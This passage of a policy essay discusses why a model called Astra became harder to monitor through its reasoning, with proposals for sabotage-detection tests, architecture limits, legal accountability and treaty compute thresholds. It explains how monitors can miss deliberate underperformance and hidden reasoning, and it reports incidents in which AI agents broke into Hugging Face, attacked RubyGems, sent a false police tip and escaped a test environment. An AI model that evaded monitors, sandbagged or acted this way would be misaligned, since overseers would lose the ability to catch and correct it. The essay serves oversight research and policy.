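Pachocki's figure changed some minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had first called the news very bad if true, now described the increase in opaque serial depth as minor. The figure rules out a model that runs for hundreds of hidden steps between words, but the change could still be significant, because Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and not with its predecessor, Sol. If Sol was about as deep as GPT-4, Astra could be twice as deep as Sol, and Sheffield and colleagues consider a doubling through loops equivalent to years of ordinary scaling.

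The cause of the decline is still uncertain. Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed it to a jump in intelligence. He reported that control over the chain of thought had increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, and that over several generations of models it had risen along with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't rule out the loops as a partial cause. Loops are one way to increase that ability, so the same correlation would appear if they had contributed. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve this ability.

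*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for greater intelligence alone to explain. It was well off the earlier trend, and the round-up's author knows of nobody who predicted it. But a single departure from a trend doesn't show what caused it. OpenAI could also have changed its training data or accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought, which the round-up says happened at Anthropic.

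OpenAI could test its explanation by training two medium-sized models that differ only in whether they use loops, then comparing how well monitors work on each. It could also publish the depth of Sol and Astra, using the same definition for both. Neither step would require it to reveal the full architecture. The UK AI Security Institute could help by finishing its evaluation. It found a large increase in what Astra could do without a chain of thought, but it couldn't rule out that Astra had seen some of the problems in training, and it didn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

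The answer also affects how much weight other safety evidence deserves. OpenAI bases part of its case that Astra is well aligned on what monitors find in its chain of thought. If Astra writes down less of what would count against it, finding nothing bad there is weaker evidence that it is well aligned. Korbak replied that OpenAI's monitors in practice see the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and still work reliably. That is reassuring about a model that tries to delete files, but less so about one that deliberately does badly on a test, because a poor answer may look like the model's best effort.

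### What the co-authors wanted instead

The co-authors disagreed less about policy than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged him to help create an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications. Wang wanted several laboratories to commit to avoiding neuralese. Korbak defended OpenAI's account of Astra but also hoped laboratories would jointly promise never to train a frontier-scale recurrent model. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki called for widely mandated safety requirements that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

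People who disagreed about whether Astra was dangerous could still agree that companies shouldn't settle the matter alone. They hadn't agreed on whether a standard should limit the architecture, as Korbak and Wang wanted, or require good monitoring and leave the architecture to the company.

### An outcome test that leaves the design free

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher and another of the 41, proposed an outcome test. Companies would commit to using a model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. Testers would give the model an ordinary job and a harmful side task, and push it to hide the side task as well as it could. This would measure the model's ability to sabotage covertly, regardless of whether it would choose to. The monitor could use any method the company uses in practice, including tools that interpret the model's internal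 numbers.

A company could therefore use any number of loops, as long as its monitors could still oversee the model. If the model failed the test, the company could improve the monitor or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor. Hubinger expected both supporters and sceptics of chain-of-thought monitoring to accept this. Those who believe that hidden reasoning is harmless should expect such models to pass, and those who disagree should expect them to fail.

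The proposal has another advantage if OpenAI is right about Astra. Most of the loss in monitorability would then have come from something other than loops, so a rule against loops would have prevented very little of it. An outcome test would detect the loss whatever its cause.

Critics replied that the test, like a capability threshold, would come too late, because the company's staff would already want to release the model and could argue about whether the testers pushed too hard or too little. Hubinger thinks this is probably the trickiest part of his proposal. Training a replacement with a different architecture would be extremely expensive, so a company might make a small adjustment and declare the problem solved. The same argument would recur with every new model. A rule about architecture would settle the matter before anyone had spent the money.

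The test would also cover only the kinds of sabotage that its designers had thought of. Suppose a model tries 300 sabotage tasks and the monitor catches it every time. By the usual statistical rule, the tester could be 95% confident that the model would escape detection on fewer than 1% of similar tasks, but that figure wouldn't apply to a different kind of misbehaviour. A readable chain of thought can reveal something that nobody was looking for, as it did when investigators pieced together what happened at Hugging Face.

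Defenders of the outcome test answered that it is easier to get a design dropped once there is clear evidence against it than on suspicion alone. This is a good point, but the evidence might arrive slowly. Suppose a model can solve problems that take a person 4 minutes without writing anything down, and that this figure normally grows by half with each generation. A new architecture has no immediate effect but makes the figure double each time:

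| Generations later | Old architecture | New architecture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.0 |
| 1 | 6 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.3 |
| 2 | 9 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.8 |
| 3 | 13.5 minutes | 32 minutes | 2.4 |

If the measurements could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, nobody could be confident of the difference until the second generation. In reality, the company would have only the column for the new architecture and would have to guess the other column. By the time the evidence was convincing, the company might have rebuilt its software and chips around the new design.

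OpenAI's decisions provide some evidence on whether companies will give up a finished model. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, which shows that a test can stop a release. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months, despite the further decline in monitorability, and it hasn't said that it will abandon loops. This favours the critics on architecture, though one company's behaviour over one autumn is limited evidence. A record of what developers did each time a model failed an internal test would help to settle the question.

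Several participants saw no need to choose between an agreement on architecture and outcome tests. The agreement could prevent the most extreme designs, while the tests could detect losses from other causes. One suggestion was to publish the test results and have an outside organisation check them, but set no pass mark. Companies would then have less reason to manipulate the tests, and researchers could include experimental tests too unreliable for a pass mark.

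### Whether a design rule can be precise enough

A rule against "neuralese" or "unmonitorable reasoning" would be hard to enforce, because people use these terms for different things. Some mean a chain of thought that has become garbled during training. Others mean any architecture that does more work between written tokens, which would include a conventional transformer with extra layers. Kahn describes another technique, Prefix Sliding, in which the model keeps the original prompt and its most recent reasoning but discards much of the text in between. He counts it among the methods that can destroy part of the chain of thought. But the developer could presumably save the discarded text for a monitor to read, so it isn't obvious that a rule should treat Prefix Sliding like a loop.

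Other participants answered that the most dangerous architectures can be defined exactly. Opaque serial depth has a fixed maximum in a conventional transformer but can grow with every step in a latent reasoning model, so a rule could forbid architectures with unbounded depth.

This definition is clear, but a company could easily get round it. If the 60-layer model used earlier went through its layers a million times before producing each token, its depth would be 5.16 billion. That is still a fixed maximum, so a rule against unbounded depth would permit it. A useful rule would also need a numerical limit, and although depth can be calculated exactly, mathematics alone can't determine where to set that limit.

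Even a good limit would do nothing about the gradual losses from better pre-training and shorter chains of thought. A design rule of this kind is best understood as protection against one sudden, very large loss. Astra, as OpenAI describes it, is far from that point, so the rule would probably have allowed it.

### The legal argument for readable reasoning

Hubinger and his critics mostly debate how to catch a model before it does harm, but lawyers also care about what happens afterwards. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize. They begin with the year's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents sent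 a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaped from a testing environment and hacked several companies.

Readable reasoning would matter in such cases because legal responsibility often depends on what someone intended, knew or should have foreseen. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, investigators may want to know whether a user told it to, whether it misunderstood an instruction, or whether it had pursued the same aim in earlier tasks. Server logs show what the agent did, but its chain of thought may also show why it did it and whether the developer had missed a warning. This could decide whether the user or the developer should pay for the damage.

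This gives some support to a design rule, because a model could pass Hubinger's test and still leave investigators with very little to read. A monitor that stops an attack by detecting suspicious patterns in a model's internal numbers may leave a court without an explanation of the attack. But a chain of thought can be incomplete or misleading, so a judge shouldn't treat it as a confession. The legal argument also supports a simpler rule for any architecture, that companies must keep complete records of what their agents wrote and did.

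### Treaty limits a thousandfold apart

Experts can also agree on the form of a rule and disagree enormously about the number. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four concentrate on verification and leave the compute limit open. The remaining proposals, which Scher, Al Ramiah and Miotti each wrote with co-authors and Aguirre wrote alone, all date from 2025 and would ban training runs above these limits:

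| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring above | Ban on computing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and co-authors | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | None |
| Al Ramiah and co-authors | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and co-authors | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

The first two proposals would have banned GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the others would have required a licence for it. The earlier 70-billion-parameter example, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed the limit that Scher and co-authors propose, but Miotti and Aguirre wouldn't require a licence for it.

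Miotti and co-authors and Aguirre appear to agree on a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but their limits on speed differ by a factor of ten. A data centre would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at Aguirre's maximum speed, and more than three years at the maximum speed that Miotti and co-authors allow. A developer planning a training run might care more about that difference than about the shared limit.

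A lower limit stops more training but requires a more intrusive search for violations. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 100 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 would fit in a 12-metre shipping container, with cooling equipment that looks like an ordinary building's. At half their peak speed, those chips would take nearly eight months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than 600 years to reach 10²⁷. Scher and co-authors would start monitoring at 16 H100s, so inspectors would have to look for installations much smaller than that container.

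The proposals also differ in how much existing AI development they would permit and how much inspection they would ask countries to accept, so the thousandfold spread doesn't mean that one group considers AI a thousand times more dangerous than another does. Better evidence could narrow the range. For instance, researchers could estimate each year how much compute it takes to reach a particular dangerous ability with the best current methods. But governments would still have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept, because someone who accepts a 1% chance of missing a dangerous run and someone who accepts only 0.01% will choose different limits from the same data.

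### What readable reasoning costs

OpenAI had commercial reasons to use loops. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched conventional ones with 50% to 90% less computing. At 50%, a company that spends $4 billion a year running its models would save $2 billion. OpenAI may save much less on Astra, because it limited the technique. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to copy a model by training their own on its chain of thought.

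In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe this as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if developers kept readable architectures, but each developer fears that a rival will switch to a cheaper one. They call the cost to a developer of keeping its architecture readable the "monitorability tax", and argue that the right policy depends on how large the tax is compared with the benefit to society. Voluntary promises may be enough if the tax is small, but a large tax will tempt companies to break them, and a government may have to legislate. If a law would drive development abroad, governments may need an international agreement.

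Nobody knows how much efficiency developers will eventually give up by avoiding neuralese. In one informal poll of people who work on technical AI safety, the median guess was that full neuralese would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches human-level general ability. The guesses varied hugely, and the sample wasn't representative. A regulator could get better evidence by asking each developer, in confidence, how much computing its looped and conventional prototypes need for the same performance. Developers who want to avoid a rule would have a reason to exaggerate the saving, so an outside team should repeat some of the comparisons.

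Restraint also has some benefit for the company. A developer that can't follow what its agents are doing will struggle to correct their mistakes, and customers may hesitate to trust them. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon. That would make voluntary restraint easier, but only if a company noticed the problem before its agents did serious damage.

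### Acting before the experts agree

A regulator could start with structured expert elicitation, which engineers have long used to estimate the risk of rare nuclear accidents. Each expert privately answers a precise question with a range and gives reasons, then reads the other experts' reasons and may revise the answer. The organisers also ask test questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the right answer for 18 out of 20 test questions is well calibrated, while one who manages only 10 is overconfident and should have less influence on the combined estimate.

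For Astra, the organisers could usefully ask experts how much of the decline in monitorability would disappear if OpenAI retrained the model without loops. The answers would separate people who blame the loops for the decline from people who merely dislike them. The organisers could also use the monitorability scores of new models as test questions, by asking experts to predict them before each release. But many of the people who know most about Astra's architecture work for OpenAI, and outsiders would be guessing without basic facts. Elicitation also can't resolve disagreements about how much risk is acceptable, though it can show that this is what people disagree about.

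Disclosure would therefore have to come early. The argument over Astra improved considerably after Pachocki published a single comparison, even though the comparison was imprecise and nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed it. If he had published it with the model's design before the leak, much of the alarm might never have arisen. Dean Ball, a policy analyst at OpenAI, complained that people were arguing about complex technical claims on social media with almost no reliable information. He compared this to arguing about a company's finances without audited accounts, and called for laws establishing audits and independent technical assessments.

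Delaney and colleagues think some steps are worthwhile however large the monitorability tax turns out to be. Developers should publish evaluations of monitorability, governments should prepare ways to verify compliance with any later rule, and researchers should look for ways to monitor the architectures that might replace current ones. These steps are easy to support because they commit nobody to a particular rule, but they also wouldn't stop a company from adopting a dangerous architecture.

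A provisional rule could prevent the most extreme changes while researchers collect evidence. For example, a legislature could impose a two-year ban on training frontier models with an opaque serial depth above 34,000, the review trigger suggested earlier. Few if any companies would currently have to change their plans for existing products. During the ban, developers would have to compare looped and conventional models and give the regulator the results. The law would state in advance which results would justify keeping, raising or removing the limit.

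The 2025 paper's warning about firm commitments is a good reason to include an expiry date. If researchers learn to read a model's internal numbers reliably, a permanent limit would block useful designs for no benefit. But companies might spend the two years of a temporary limit preparing, then put enormous amounts of computing into the new architectures as soon as it expired, which could produce a sudden jump in capabilities. The regulator could reduce this danger by raising the limit in stages, perhaps doubling it each time monitors proved able to keep up.

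The legislature would also have to decide what happens if the evidence is still unclear on the review date. If the limit lapses automatically, companies benefit from keeping the evidence unclear. If it continues automatically, they have a reason to run the comparisons and share the results, but a mistaken rule could stay in force for years because nobody gets round to repealing it. A compromise would allow one automatic extension of a year and then require a new vote.
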